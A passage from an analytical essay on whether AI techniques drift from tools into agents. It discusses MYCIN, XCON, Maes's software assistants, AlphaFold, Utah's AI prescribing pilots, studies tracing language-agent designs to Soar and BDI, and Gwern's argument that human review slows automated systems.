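MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two of the 80 ratings each received. The ten cases suggest that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists, but they are too few to show that it was better. It also prescribed more selectively than the patients' own doctors, who in six of the ten cases gave two or three drugs when one or none would have been enough.

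Still, doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. Yu and colleagues had left open whether doctors would accept it, how it would affect patients, what it would cost, and what the legal implications were. The system was also inconvenient, because hospitals kept most records on paper and somebody had to type in the details of every case.

Nobody seems to have tried to let MYCIN order drugs by itself. The related system closest to an agent was VM, or Ventilator Manager, which Lawrence Fagan built soon afterwards. VM repeatedly read measurements from intensive-care patients on breathing machines and revised its assessment as the measurements changed, but it could only suggest adjustments for the staff to make.

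MYCIN does not clearly support either side of the argument. It was accurate enough to give advice, but hospitals did not adopt it even as a tool, so they never had to choose between a version that advised and one that acted on its own.

### R1 and its supervisor

R1, later called XCON, went into daily use. Its owner, the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), let customers choose from about 400 supported components, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Some orders lacked essential parts or included incompatible ones. Several conventional programs had failed to solve this problem before John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University tried production rules. R1 took a customer's order, added or substituted parts where necessary, and drew diagrams showing where the 90 or so components should go.

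McDermott's *The Formative Years* includes an English translation of one of R1's rules. If R1 is placing modules, has picked a certain kind of terminal interface, and has found a suitable slot for it, R1 checks whether there is panel space. A typical order took about 1,000 such steps. McDermott had expected R1 to propose arrangements and then test them, but with enough rules and the subtasks in the right order, R1 could recognize the correct next step and never had to undo one.

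In late 1979, six experts checked R1's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, ten of them in details finer than human configurers worked out. DEC began using R1 regularly in January 1980. The employee who had configured these machines became R1's "supervisor", checking its diagrams and passing the correct ones to the technicians who built the computers.

The early results were worse than the test had suggested. From May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. Roughly two-fifths of those reports came from faulty input or the reporter's confusion, so R1's rules or data were wrong on perhaps a quarter of orders. R1 improved as DEC added rules. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a short teaching summary, reports that by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated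 $25 million a year. How the savings were estimated is unclear. Keeping the rules up to date was expensive, and Polit's *R1 And Beyond* says maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. R1 had grown from 750 rules to 2,500 within a few years, and DEC set up a fourteen-week course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, to train people to maintain such systems.

Adding parts on its own initiative could make R1 less useful, as a complaint from one factory shows. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and a main reason for building R1 was to add the missing parts. But the factory assembled what it could and asked the customer whether to add the missing parts or ship the leftover ones as spares. It could not use R1's diagrams for assembly because they showed a machine that the customer had not agreed to buy. McDermott and two colleagues at DEC changed the program to configure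 such orders a second time, leaving out the parts that could not work without the missing ones.

DEC removed some of the people between its programs by developing XSEL, which helped sales staff choose components and passed the order directly to XCON. Salespeople still talked to customers, and technicians still assembled the computers. Replacing the technicians would have required robots that could build a different machine each time, and better rules would not have helped with that.

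The core technique could also run an agent. The Soar team rebuilt about a quarter of R1 in Soar, which later flew simulated aircraft. From around 1980, the Danish company F. L. Smidth sold controllers that ran cement kilns using rules based on how human operators ran them. R1's history also suggests that military funding may not fully explain why researchers built agents. DARPA, which paid for Shakey and Soar, also sponsored the research behind R1's programming language, and that research led to a tool.

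### Software assistants and their critics

In the early 1990s Pattie Maes and colleagues at the MIT Media Laboratory built assistants that handled email, scheduled meetings and selected news. Unlike MYCIN and R1, these assistants were designed as agents and learned from their users instead of relying on handwritten rules.

The email assistant recorded what its user did with each message, along with features of the message such as the sender. When a new message arrived, it looked up the most similar old ones, predicted that the user would do the same again, and calculated its confidence in that prediction. The user set two confidence thresholds. Above the lower one, called "tell-me", the assistant suggested the action, and above the higher one, called "do-it", it took the action itself.

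If the thresholds are 0.5 for making a suggestion and 0.9 for acting without asking, and the user filed four of the five most similar messages under "Travel", the assistant offers to file the new message there. Its confidence is 0.8, with all five messages counted equally. Once it has enough consistent examples to reach 0.95, it files such messages without asking. The user can change the 0.9 threshold at any time, and so decide whether the assistant acts as a tool or an agent on a given prediction.

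Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland preferred direct manipulation, in which people see the objects they are working on, act on them by pointing, and can immediately see and reverse the result. Shneiderman and Maes debated the subject at a conference on human-computer interaction in 1997. In their announcement, *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation*, Maes, Shneiderman and Miller (1997) promised that the issues would be "hotly contested".

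Shneiderman thought people should be able to understand, predict and control their software, and should remain responsible for what it did. An adaptive program makes this harder because it may treat two similar messages differently for reasons the user can't see. Maes argued that computers now gave untrained people access to far more information than they could manage by hand, so they would have to delegate some of the work. She saw agents as an addition to direct manipulation and wanted users to be able to bypass them.

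Their main disagreement was therefore about how much people could reasonably do for themselves. Nobody can look through 100,000 albums one at a time, so Shneiderman's group let people narrow down a large collection with sliders and watch the display change. That works well for someone who wants a 1950s comedy, but it is less help to someone who just wants to hear something good.

Maes's group also built Ringo, which started in 1994 and recommended music by email. Users rated artists from 1 to 7, and Ringo predicted a person's rating of an unfamiliar artist from the ratings of people with similar tastes, giving the most similar people the most weight. If one person has a similarity of 0.9 and gave the artist a 7, and another has a similarity of 0.6 and gave a 4, the prediction is (0.9 × 7 + 0.6 × 4) / 1.5, or 5.8. Ringo grew into a company called Firefly, which Microsoft bought in 1998 and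 soon closed. By then online shops were using related methods, and recommendation became one of the most widespread uses of machine learning, unlike the assistants that filed email and arranged meetings.

There is little direct evidence about why, but some differences may explain it. A recommender could learn from thousands of other people, while a personal assistant had to wait for one user to supply examples. An assistant that arranged meetings also needed access to other people's calendars, while Ringo needed only ratings. And people still wanted to listen to the recommended music themselves, which left an agent little to do except buy the album, a task that took the user a minute.

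Spam filters, by contrast, move unwanted messages out of the inbox without the user's approval, because giving it would take as long as deleting each message by hand. They keep those messages in a folder where the user can find any removed by mistake. More than a billion people have a spam filter, which is a small agent by the definition used for the thermostat.

Over the last 30 years, some recommenders have also become more like agents. A video service can automatically play the next clip, observe whether the viewer keeps watching, and use this to choose another. Such a service has a control loop and full authority over what appears on the screen. By 2019 Google researchers had used reinforcement learning to train part of YouTube's recommendation system. An online shop's list of suggested books, by contrast, is still plainly a tool.

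### Routes and translations

A route planner returns a path and an estimated time, and a driver decides whether to follow it. Since phones gained satellite positioning, most navigation apps have also had something close to a control loop. If the driver misses a turn, the app detects it and calculates a new route. The app lacks only control of the steering. The driver is steering anyway, so following the instructions takes little extra effort.

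Self-driving cars are agents that use the same kind of prediction to plan their routes. Alphabet, which owns both Google Maps and the self-driving car company Waymo, has kept offering the tool while developing the agent. The two serve different people, since most drivers already have a car, and better map software can't make it drive itself.

A delivery driver whose employer expects drivers to follow the planned route has less freedom to depart from it than a tourist using the same navigation app. In practice, software can have considerable control over a task even when a human carries out every step.

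Machine translation programs are further from being agents. They take a sentence in one language, return one in another, and then stop. Google switched its translation service to neural networks in 2016, which made the output much more fluent, but people still used it to read menus, web pages and letters. Where mistakes matter, as in contracts, a professional translator often corrects the output.

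People don't always check a tool's output before acting on it. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post that said "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software had translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and no Arabic-speaking officer read the original before the arrest. The police released him within hours. The translator was a tool and people made the decision, but leaving the action to a person protects against errors only if that person has the time and knowledge to notice them.

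Research on translation also produced the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language-model agents. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. OpenAI and others then used it to predict text in general, and developers built the resulting models into agents. Translation systems themselves remained tools. An agent that answers a customer's email in Portuguese has to translate, but nobody needed to turn a translation system into an agent to give it that ability.

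### AlphaFold

AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, the small molecules that make it up. Determining a structure in a laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 won a regular competition in which teams predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organizers considered a score of about 90 comparable to an experimental result. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute then set up a free database, which held more than 200 million predicted structures by 2022.

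AlphaFold outputs coordinates for the protein's atoms and a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. Biologists use these scores to decide which parts of a structure to rely on. They may then look for a place where a drug could attach, or design an experiment to test what the protein does. AlphaFold feeds its output back through the network a few times to refine it, but this isn't a control loop, because nothing outside the computer changes between passes.

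AlphaFold came from DeepMind, which had already built agents that played Atari games and Go. But biologists had deposited well over 100,000 known protein structures in a public archive, so the network could learn by comparing its predictions with the right answers. Learning by trial and error would have added nothing useful, and each new reward from the real world would have required a laboratory experiment. AlphaFold is a better test of convergence pressure than MYCIN because its developers had the skills, money and inclination to build agents and still chose to build a predictor.

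Agents now use AlphaFold as a component. In the Virtual Lab, a system from Stanford and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, several language-model agents take on roles such as immunologist and computational biologist and discuss a project in meetings. The researchers asked them to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that bind to recent variants of the coronavirus. The agents decided to modify four existing nanobodies and wrote the procedure. One program proposed mutations, a version of AlphaFold predicted how each mutated nanobody would fit against the virus, and a third program estimated how tightly it would bind. The agents used the results to choose which designs to keep.

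People then made 92 of the designs in a laboratory, and two of these bound better to a recent variant. AlphaFold returned structures, as it does for a biologist, but another program, rather than a person, decided what to do with them. A researcher still set the goal, and people still ran the experiments. AlphaFold itself is no more of an agent than before, so an assessment of its capabilities alone would miss this change.

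### When it pays to let a program act

AlphaFold and translation systems give users most of what they want by producing a predicted protein structure or a translated text. Once a reader has a translated letter, there is no obvious next step that every reader would want a program to take. Greater accuracy should not change this, because even a perfect translation would not create such a step.

Elsewhere there is an action to automate, and the question is whether a person should approve it. Let p be the chance that the program is right, L the cost of a mistake, q the share of mistakes that a reviewer would catch, and c the cost of reviewing one decision. Skipping the review pays if

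(1 − p) × q × L < c

An assistant should act without asking only if the average loss that a review would prevent is smaller than the effort of reviewing. Take an assistant that files email. Approving a suggestion might take two seconds, and hunting for a misfiled message might take five minutes. If the user would notice every mistake when reviewing, the assistant has to be right more than 99.3 percent of the time before it should act without asking. If the user would notice only half of them, 98.7 percent is enough. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why assistants could struggle even on a low-stakes task, since approving a suggestion took so little time that a program had to be almost perfect to be worth trusting on its own.

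A mistake with meningitis may kill the patient, and the doctor must examine the patient anyway, so hardly any level of accuracy would justify skipping the doctor's review. A spam filter that asked before acting would be pointless, because answering would take about as much effort as the filter saves. Programming agents are closer to spam filters, since they take many small steps and a programmer can usually undo a bad one.

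The formula leaves out the law, which may require a human decision even where review costs more than it saves. For example, US states generally reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. If such laws were the main reason medical AI has stayed in an advisory role, systems should start prescribing once a state relaxed them.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can agree with another regulator to waive particular rules for one company and one product for a limited time. For its first prescribing pilot, the state made exceptions to its laws on professional licensure, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*.

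In that pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. At first, a physician approved every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. In the first five months of results, the system generally agreed with the physicians, though Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and the physicians reported the data themselves.

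In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused a day later in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Officials argued that the pilot was safe because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and pointed out that the board's role was advisory. Their safety argument covers only the first phase, while the board was concerned about the system authorizing renewals without enough clinical oversight. The state did tighten the requirement for moving to the next phase, from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 for each group of medications.

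In October 2026 Utah went further and approved an AI system that starts new treatments. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Nolla Health's system prescribes for acne, at prices from $4.99 a month. It uses photographs of the patient's face and structured clinical data, and can choose only from a list of topical treatments that people approved in advance. It must turn away or refer children, pregnant patients and anyone with severe acne.

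Physician review loosens in three stages. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) differs in some details from the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah Office of AI Policy |
|---|---|---|
| First | A physician approves each prescription in advance, for 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve each prescription in advance |
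| Second | The system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily, for 500 patients | Physicians review prescriptions weekly, after they have agreed with the system at least 95 percent of the time over hundreds of cases |
| Third | A physician reviews a sample each week | Physicians audit at least 10 percent each month |

In both accounts, the physician goes from approving prescriptions to checking them afterwards. The program's authority to act changes across the three stages, but the program itself stays the same and still makes one decision about one patient at a time.

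The law still requires a responsible human at every stage. Every prescription is issued under a supervising physician's licence, patients keep their right to sue, and the company needs insurance or enough money of its own to cover claims. But in the later stages, the physician may see a prescription only after the patient has it, or not at all. The law can therefore require a responsible person without requiring that person to decide each case. Other professions with a licensed person in charge, such as accountancy or engineering, could in principle make a similar arrangement.

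The harm that errors could do may have been an obstacle as well as the law. Utah says it is less willing to test a use the more harm a wrong answer could do and the harder that harm would be to undo. It has kept emergency care and controlled substances out of its prescribing pilots, so MYCIN's meningitis patients would not have qualified. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its system's recommendations. At 96 percent, a physician would disagree with about 20 of the first 500 prescriptions the system issued alone, assuming one for each patient. With acne creams, most such disagreements should do little harm, and a patient can stop using a cream. Because Utah relaxed its rules where errors would do little harm, it is hard to separate the effect of the law from the effect of the potential harm. The law may largely be a way of dealing with that harm.

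Review is also harder to get for Nolla's patients than it was for MYCIN's. Patients with meningitis already had a hospital doctor treating them, whereas someone with mild acne may have to wait weeks for an appointment. The company says that about one in three Americans live in places short of health care. In the formula, c is larger and L is smaller, and both favor letting the program act.

Utah's permission for the pilot expires on October 5, 2027, and a single severe adverse event before then would return every prescribing decision to a physician. A state also can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises questions about whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review and whether an AI tool may prescribe at all.

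## What the cases share and how independent they are

Expert systems, translation programs and AlphaFold are evidence that AI techniques aren't automatically built into agents. The six cases that did produce agents could still be evidence of convergence pressure, but only if they share important features and arose at least partly independently.

| Case | Core technique | Began as a tool? | Main funders | Control loop | Authority to act | Outcome | What survived |
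|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakey | Heuristic search and logical proof | The techniques did, the robot did not | ARPA | Compares the world with the plan after each action | Full, in seven rooms | Ended in 1972 as funding moved elsewhere | A\*, the STRIPS way of describing actions, line detection |
| Soar | Production rules | Yes | DARPA, US Office of Naval Research | Repeats a decision cycle with fresh input | Wide, in simulated combat | Flew aircraft in training exercises | The architecture, still used mainly for agents |
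| BDI agents (OASIS) | Handwritten plans and stored intentions | No | Australia's Civil Aviation Authority, SRI | Updates beliefs and intentions on every cycle | None at Sydney, wide in combat simulations | Passed its trials, but Sydney later used another program | A niche in defence simulation |
| Deep reinforcement learning | Neural networks | Image classifiers did, game players did not | Google, OpenAI | Picks an action from the latest frames | Full, inside games | Won at Go, did poorly on web tasks | A way to train language models |
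| Language models in scaffolds | Language models | Yes | AI companies, universities, hobbyists | Adds each result to the next prompt | From reading web pages to running commands | Great interest, frequent failures | The basic loop |
| Computer-use agents | Language models trained on multi-step tasks | Yes | AI companies | Takes a new screenshot after each action | Set by developer and user | Standard in leading models | In current use |

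### Similar loops, different beginnings

All six kinds of system keep a record of the current situation, have a goal, choose an action and check what happened. Shakey's record was a list of logical statements, a BDI agent's is its beliefs, and a language model's is mostly its prompt. People set the goal in every case. Even Voyager, which proposed its own tasks, worked towards an aim its makers had fixed.

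This resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of it follows from the definition of an agent. A system with no goal, or no way to observe results, would not be in the table. Similarities that the definition doesn't require are more informative. The designers of Shakey, Soar and BDI agents all had to decide when an agent should stop and think again, and developers of language-model agents still have trouble getting them to stop at the right point. So agents probably face some of the same problems whatever their core technique. But these problems arise after somebody has decided to build an agent, so they don't show whether there is convergence pressure, which is a claim about that decision.

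The cases differ most in how they began. The Soar team had a working problem solver before giving it a robot arm, and developers had a successful text predictor before they let it run commands. Convergence pressure predicts this order. But SRI and DeepMind wanted agents from the start and looked for techniques to build them, and the designers of OASIS started from a theory of agents, although air traffic controllers used the result as a tool. Some techniques moved from agents to tools. A\*, for example, came out of a robot project and is now used mostly in route planners.

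Across the cases, as with BDI agents, authority to act seems to have depended on the setting more than on the technique.

### Tracing designs from older architectures

If the builders of language-model agents copied their designs from Soar or BDI, the newer agents are not a separate discovery. Fan and Lan (2026) looked for such links in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*. They compared ten older families of architecture, including Soar, ACT-R and BDI, with eight modern runtimes and 42 further systems, using material available by July 26, 2026. A runtime is the software that runs a language-model agent and tracks its state, much like a scaffold.

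Fan and Lan compared individual mechanisms instead of whole systems. For each mechanism, they recorded what information it uses, what controls it, what triggers it, what it stores, how it handles failure, how it learns and how it manages resources. They did not count two mechanisms as a match just because both have the same name. For example, many runtimes can save a checkpoint and resume from it later, but Fan and Lan did not count this as a version of Soar's impasse because saving a checkpoint does not open a separate workspace for solving a particular kind of problem.

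Each match received one of four codes for the relation between the old mechanism and the new one. Their detailed ledger contains 19 matches.

| Code | What it requires | Example | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, documented lineage | The modern source names the older architecture and connects it to the mechanism | Agents that put a language model inside an explicit BDI loop | 1 |
| E2, structural migration | The modern system has corresponding stored information and a corresponding control step | Shepherd, which can copy an earlier point in a run and try again from there, compared with Soar's substates | 4 |
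| E3, functional approximation | It solves a comparable control problem with a different internal organization | PALADIN, which classifies errors and picks a recovery, compared with Soar's impasses | 13 |
| E4, structural convergence | The organization is similar, and the search found no evidence of transfer | AutoGen and AgentScope, which pass messages between agents, compared with Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program whose modules shared partial guesses | 1 |

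PALADIN is a typical E3 case. When a language-model agent's call to another program fails, PALADIN identifies the type of error and retrieves a suitable way to recover. Soar also responds according to the type of problem, but it does so in a protected substate and then turns the solution into a new rule. Fan and Lan found separate modern systems that diagnose failures, retry on a protected copy, or learn from past attempts, but none that connects all these steps as Soar does.

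A second scale, from D0 to D4, measures how fully a modern system implements the mechanism. At D0, the system has only a similar idea or label. At D3, a trigger automatically starts the corresponding step, and at D4 the system also changes its later behaviour based on the results. Eighteen of the 19 matches reached D3 or D4, so the similarities are in how the systems work, not just in vocabulary.

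Fan and Lan conclude that modern agents acquired many of these mechanisms "often through independent convergence rather than documented inheritance". Their evidence supports the lack of documentation better than it supports independence. They graded a match E1 if the modern source credited the older architecture and sorted the rest mainly by how similar the two mechanisms were, so a grade of E2 or E3 doesn't show where the newer mechanism came from. They acknowledge in their discussion of limits that a missing statement of lineage "cannot prove that no influence occurred".

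Reflexion shows why the cases may not be independent. In this method, a language-model agent uses written feedback on a failed attempt to guide its next one, and Fan and Lan classify it as a functional approximation of Soar's chunking. Two of its creators, Shunyu Yao and Karthik Narasimhan, also co-wrote CoALA, which described language-model agents in Soar's terms in the same year. They may have designed Reflexion without thinking of Soar, but they probably knew the older literature. The older families aren't fully independent of each other either. Paul Rosenbloom worked on both Soar and Sigma, which Fan and Lan count separately.

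The numbers in the table are also weak evidence of how common each relation is. Fan and Lan searched for "LLM agent" combined with terms from the older architectures, such as "intention" and "global workspace", and recorded the most developed examples they found. They did not estimate how much of the literature their search missed. One architecture, ICARUS, accounts for five of the 19 matches. One person assigned the codes, and a second author had not done the planned recoding. At least one code appears unsettled. Fan and Lan illustrate their definition of E4 by comparing AIOS, a system that schedules agents' use of computing resources, with EPIC, a model of the timing of human perception and movement. In the ledger, the same comparison is part of a match coded E3.

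Independent coders would make the similarity scores more trustworthy, but they could not settle questions of influence from the published papers alone. Interviews with the developers, or their early design notes, would be better evidence. The review also omits Shakey and the game-playing agents, so it mainly addresses how Soar and BDI relate to language-model agents.

### Have developers reinvented the agent?

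Researchers who worked on agents before language models have complained that newcomers ignore their work. In a discussion published by Robohub, Sanmay Das recalled people at the main conference on autonomous agents asking why everybody was "rediscovering the wheel". Vicent Botti makes the case at length in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*. For example, Botti criticizes IBM for presenting a smart home that coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, lights and appliances as "agentic AI", when researchers have studied such arrangements for decades as multi-agent systems. Botti accepts that language models add something important, because they can interpret an arbitrary instruction, whereas a BDI agent was limited to its library of plans.

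In *Agentifying Agentic AI*, Dignum and Dignum (2025) list ten concepts from earlier research and judge how far current systems use them. Six are missing or rarely applied, including explicit beliefs and intentions, negotiation, and ways to track which agents are trustworthy. The other four, including communication protocols and joint planning, appear only in limited form.

One of their examples shows what a protocol can add. Suppose somebody wants to avoid a visitor and has their software agent ask the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent should answer if it already knows, but it should not contact the visitor and explain who is asking. Older agent languages had separate message types for "tell me if you know" and "find out for me", while a request in ordinary English may not specify which is meant.

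*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa et al., 2025) states that the agent frameworks of large companies cite only machine-learning research. It also cites a survey that attributed 37 percent of failures in systems of several language models to poor alignment or coordination between the agents. These failures are a reason to look at older work on coordination, though the survey doesn't show that older methods would have prevented them.

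These complaints are less independent than their number suggests. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, repeat the warning but quote Botti and La Malfa's group in support. Michael Wooldridge, who co-wrote the 1995 survey of agents, is one of La Malfa's co-authors. All of these researchers have an interest in getting credit for their field, but they also know the older literature well, and anyone can check whether a company's paper cites it. Dignum and Dignum partly blame their own community, which they say failed to communicate its work.

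But there is also evidence that recent work draws on earlier agent research. In *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) argue that two recent standards respond directly to the failures of earlier ones. These are Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to other programs and data, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, which lets agents find and talk to each other. The standards of the 1990s required developers to agree on formal vocabularies. This took a lot of work, and in their view the agents of the time were too limited to make it worthwhile. The new protocols require much less because a language model can interpret loosely described information. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) openly takes its basic structure from older multi-agent research, including private memories and a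 communication channel, although it uses the old concepts as labels, without the theorems.

If developers ignored earlier agents, as the critics complain, and still arrived at similar designs, that is better evidence of convergence than if they had known the earlier work. But most of what the critics say is missing concerns groups of agents, such as negotiation and social norms. A programmer could know nothing about those subjects and still have a clear idea of a program that observes, chooses and acts.

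Resemblance alone doesn't show whether a later system inherited its design from earlier research. Wooldridge (2026), in *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, observes that DeepMind's co-Scientist, which applies several language-model agents to one problem, has exactly the structure that researchers envisaged decades ago. Its designers could have inherited that structure from those researchers or, as those researchers did, copied it from the way teams of human experts work.

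### Money, people and a textbook

ARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for Shakey and helped pay for Soar. Around 1990 it also launched the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a programme with several other sponsors that developed common languages for exchanging knowledge between intelligent systems. One of these languages, KQML, became an early language for communication between agents.

Shared military funding links Shakey and Soar but doesn't explain the whole sequence. An Australian civil authority was the main sponsor of OASIS, and private companies paid for most of the work on deep reinforcement learning and language-model agents. Military funding also didn't always lead to agents, as in the case of R1.

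More of the cases share people and institutions. SRI worked on both Shakey and BDI agents, and OpenAI built both Universe and ChatGPT agent. The companies that train computer-use agents also supplied the language models that most of the earlier scaffolds used.

Education may have had a wider effect. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which organized the whole subject around agents and became a standard textbook. According to Botti, the 2020 edition defines AI as the study of intelligent agents. The book describes agent designs ranging from simple ones that react to what they currently perceive to ones that plan, weigh outcomes and learn.

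A diagram of Botti's suggests how this way of teaching could influence what people build. It shows an agent that receives information from its environment and acts on that environment, with a box containing a question mark in between. Botti explains that AI techniques, including planning, language processing and language models, go in the box. Somebody who learned AI from diagrams like this would naturally wonder how to put a new technique in the box.

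The textbook came too late to influence Shakey, the first Soar agents or the design of OASIS. It could have influenced nearly all the professional researchers who followed, but its effect is hard to judge because Russell and Norvig were describing a field that had already become interested in agents. It probably had less influence on Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, which were created by a video game developer and a venture capitalist.

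The number of independent cases depends on which links one considers important. A strict count gives two groups. Shakey, Soar and BDI agents are linked through SRI, DARPA or the General Problem Solver, and the three later cases are linked through the same few companies. A more generous count gives four. One could count BDI separately, because its theory came from philosophy and a Soar researcher complained that the Soar and BDI communities knew too little of each other's work. One could also separate the game players from the language models, because their core techniques and the first builders of scaffolds were largely different. Under the invented odds used earlier, two cases favour convergence pressure by about 3 to 1 and four by about 10 to 1, before any reduction for techniques that stayed tools.

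If we count only techniques that were already working as tools, we are also left with two cases, Soar and language models. This may be the fairer count, because a project that sets out to build a robot is weak evidence of what happens to a technique when nobody starts with that aim.

### What histories of agents leave out

Both counts start from a list of agents, which leaves out techniques that stayed tools, even widely used ones. Bădică and colleagues, for example, describe knowledge-based systems as the central and most successful method of symbolic AI before the turn to agents in the 1990s. A list of leading techniques drawn up in the 1980s would have included them, but a history of agents can go straight from Shakey to Soar and make the progression look continuous.

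The same thing can happen within a single technique. A history of agents focuses on the neural networks that played Atari games and Go in the 2010s, though most neural networks in everyday use at the time were tools.

A count of deployed AI applications, sorted into tools and agents, would help to correct this. Each of the counts examined here falls short. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) draws on 306 survey responses and 20 in-depth interviews, covering uses such as insurance claims and human resources. Its questions were about agents that participants had worked on, so the answers can't show what share of AI applications are agents.

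*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) comes closer, because it sorts products marketed as AI agents by what they offer. A product can appear in more than one category. Of the 286 entries, 98 are for finding information, 44 for recommendations and 31 for data analysis, while only 36 are for automation. About 69 percent fall under the broader heading of insight, which covers finding, analysing and recommending things, with Netflix among the examples.

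According to the study, products on its list may not work as agents, and a marketed capability is not evidence of actual use. Still, the figures suggest a second source of bias besides forgotten tools. When "agent" is a fashionable word, companies apply it to products that mostly return information, so counting agents by their labels overstates their number.

A question in the survey behind *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) is a better starting point because it covers AI in general. German firms report whether they use each of several types, including text and image analysis, generative AI, forecasting, workflow automation, and autonomous physical systems such as warehouse robots. But these categories don't separate tools from agents. Generative AI that writes code could be a chatbot or a program that edits files and runs tests by itself, and the workflow category includes both invoice processing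 and customer-service chatbots. The answers also don't show how many systems of each type a firm uses.

Petrova and colleagues searched an index of computer science papers for phrases typical of three periods. Papers on agent communication languages peaked in 2003 at about 44 per 100,000, and papers on semantic web services, which describe online services in a form that software can interpret, peaked in 2008 at about 143. Papers on "agentic AI" reached 273 per 100,000 in 2025 and 807 in the first five months of 2026. The share has risen steeply but is still below 1 percent, although the search misses papers that describe agents in other words. The index is also incomplete before 2002, so it can't show how prominent agents were when researchers built Shakey, Soar and OASIS.

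Government surveys and inventories of AI use may be a better basis for a count, because officials don't compile them to support a narrative about agents. Somebody would still have to check whether each system has a control loop and what it may do without approval. They would also have to repeat the count over time, since doing it once in 2026 wouldn't show how many of today's agents began as tools.

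## Why tools become agents: the arguments and their limits

Gwern makes the most direct case that there is pressure to turn tools into agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues that agents are worth more economically because they don't have to wait for people. He also argues that systems able to act learn and predict better, so a tool would end up worse even at giving advice.

### Waiting for a person

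The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when one part of it gets faster. If a person takes a share h of the total time, and the machine's part becomes k times faster, then

speed-up of the whole = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

The speed-up can't exceed 1/h, however large k becomes. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, better software can at most double the firm's speed, and a competitor without an overseer has no such limit.

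If a person takes 10 percent of the time in a process, removing them speeds it up by a factor of 1/0.9, or only about 11 percent (Gwern puts the limit at 10 percent, a small error). As the machine gets faster, the person takes up a larger share of the time, so removing them speeds up the process more.

| | Person takes 50% of the time | Person takes 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up from removing the person now | 2 times | 1.1 times |
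| Largest speed-up from a better machine if the person stays | 2 times | 10 times |
| Person's share once the machine is 10 times faster | 91% | 53% |
| Speed-up from removing the person at that point | 11 times | 2.1 times |

This is the most useful part of the argument because it explains how keeping a person involved can work for years and then stop making sense. Even if nobody wants an agent at the start, improving the tool is enough to make the person the main source of delay.

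The formula assumes that the machine has to wait for a person. A reviewer who checks yesterday's work while the program does today's causes no delay, and neither does a programmer who watches a coding agent and interrupts it only when something looks wrong. Speed also has to matter, as it does when a trading firm loses a trade by being slow. A company that receives a translated contract an hour sooner may gain nothing.

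Gwern thinks people can reduce quality as well as speed, and points out that human error now causes most airline accidents. But the statistics leave out the accidents that pilots prevent, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds. The shortage of people is a better example. According to Gwern, the US Air Force has had great difficulty hiring and keeping enough pilots to oversee its drones, and the workload has been turning some of that oversight into a formality. DARPA had much the same problem when it didn't have enough people to fly all the simulated aircraft it wanted.

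Mistakes by automated systems don't always lead people to take back control. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes. Gwern isn't surprised, since he thinks no firm in that business could stay profitable if many of its decisions had to wait for a person. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden market crash in 2010, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. These limited what the programs could do without requiring a person to approve each trade.

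### Learning by choosing

Gwern argues that a system that chooses its own data, experiments and computing time should learn more than one that has to accept whatever people give it. This argument would apply even if speed didn't matter.

Choosing each test based on earlier results can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a material fails above some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a laboratory wants to find it to within about one degree. Testing at random temperatures would take roughly 1,000 tests. If the laboratory starts at 500 degrees and then tries 250 or 750, depending on the result, each test halves the range and ten tests are enough. In general, the number of tests grows with 1/ε for random testing and with log(1/ε) for repeated halving, where ε is the error allowed. Gwern cites a result of this form for a toy problem. For some experiments that compare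 several options, he cites a much smaller but still valuable gain of 50 percent or more.

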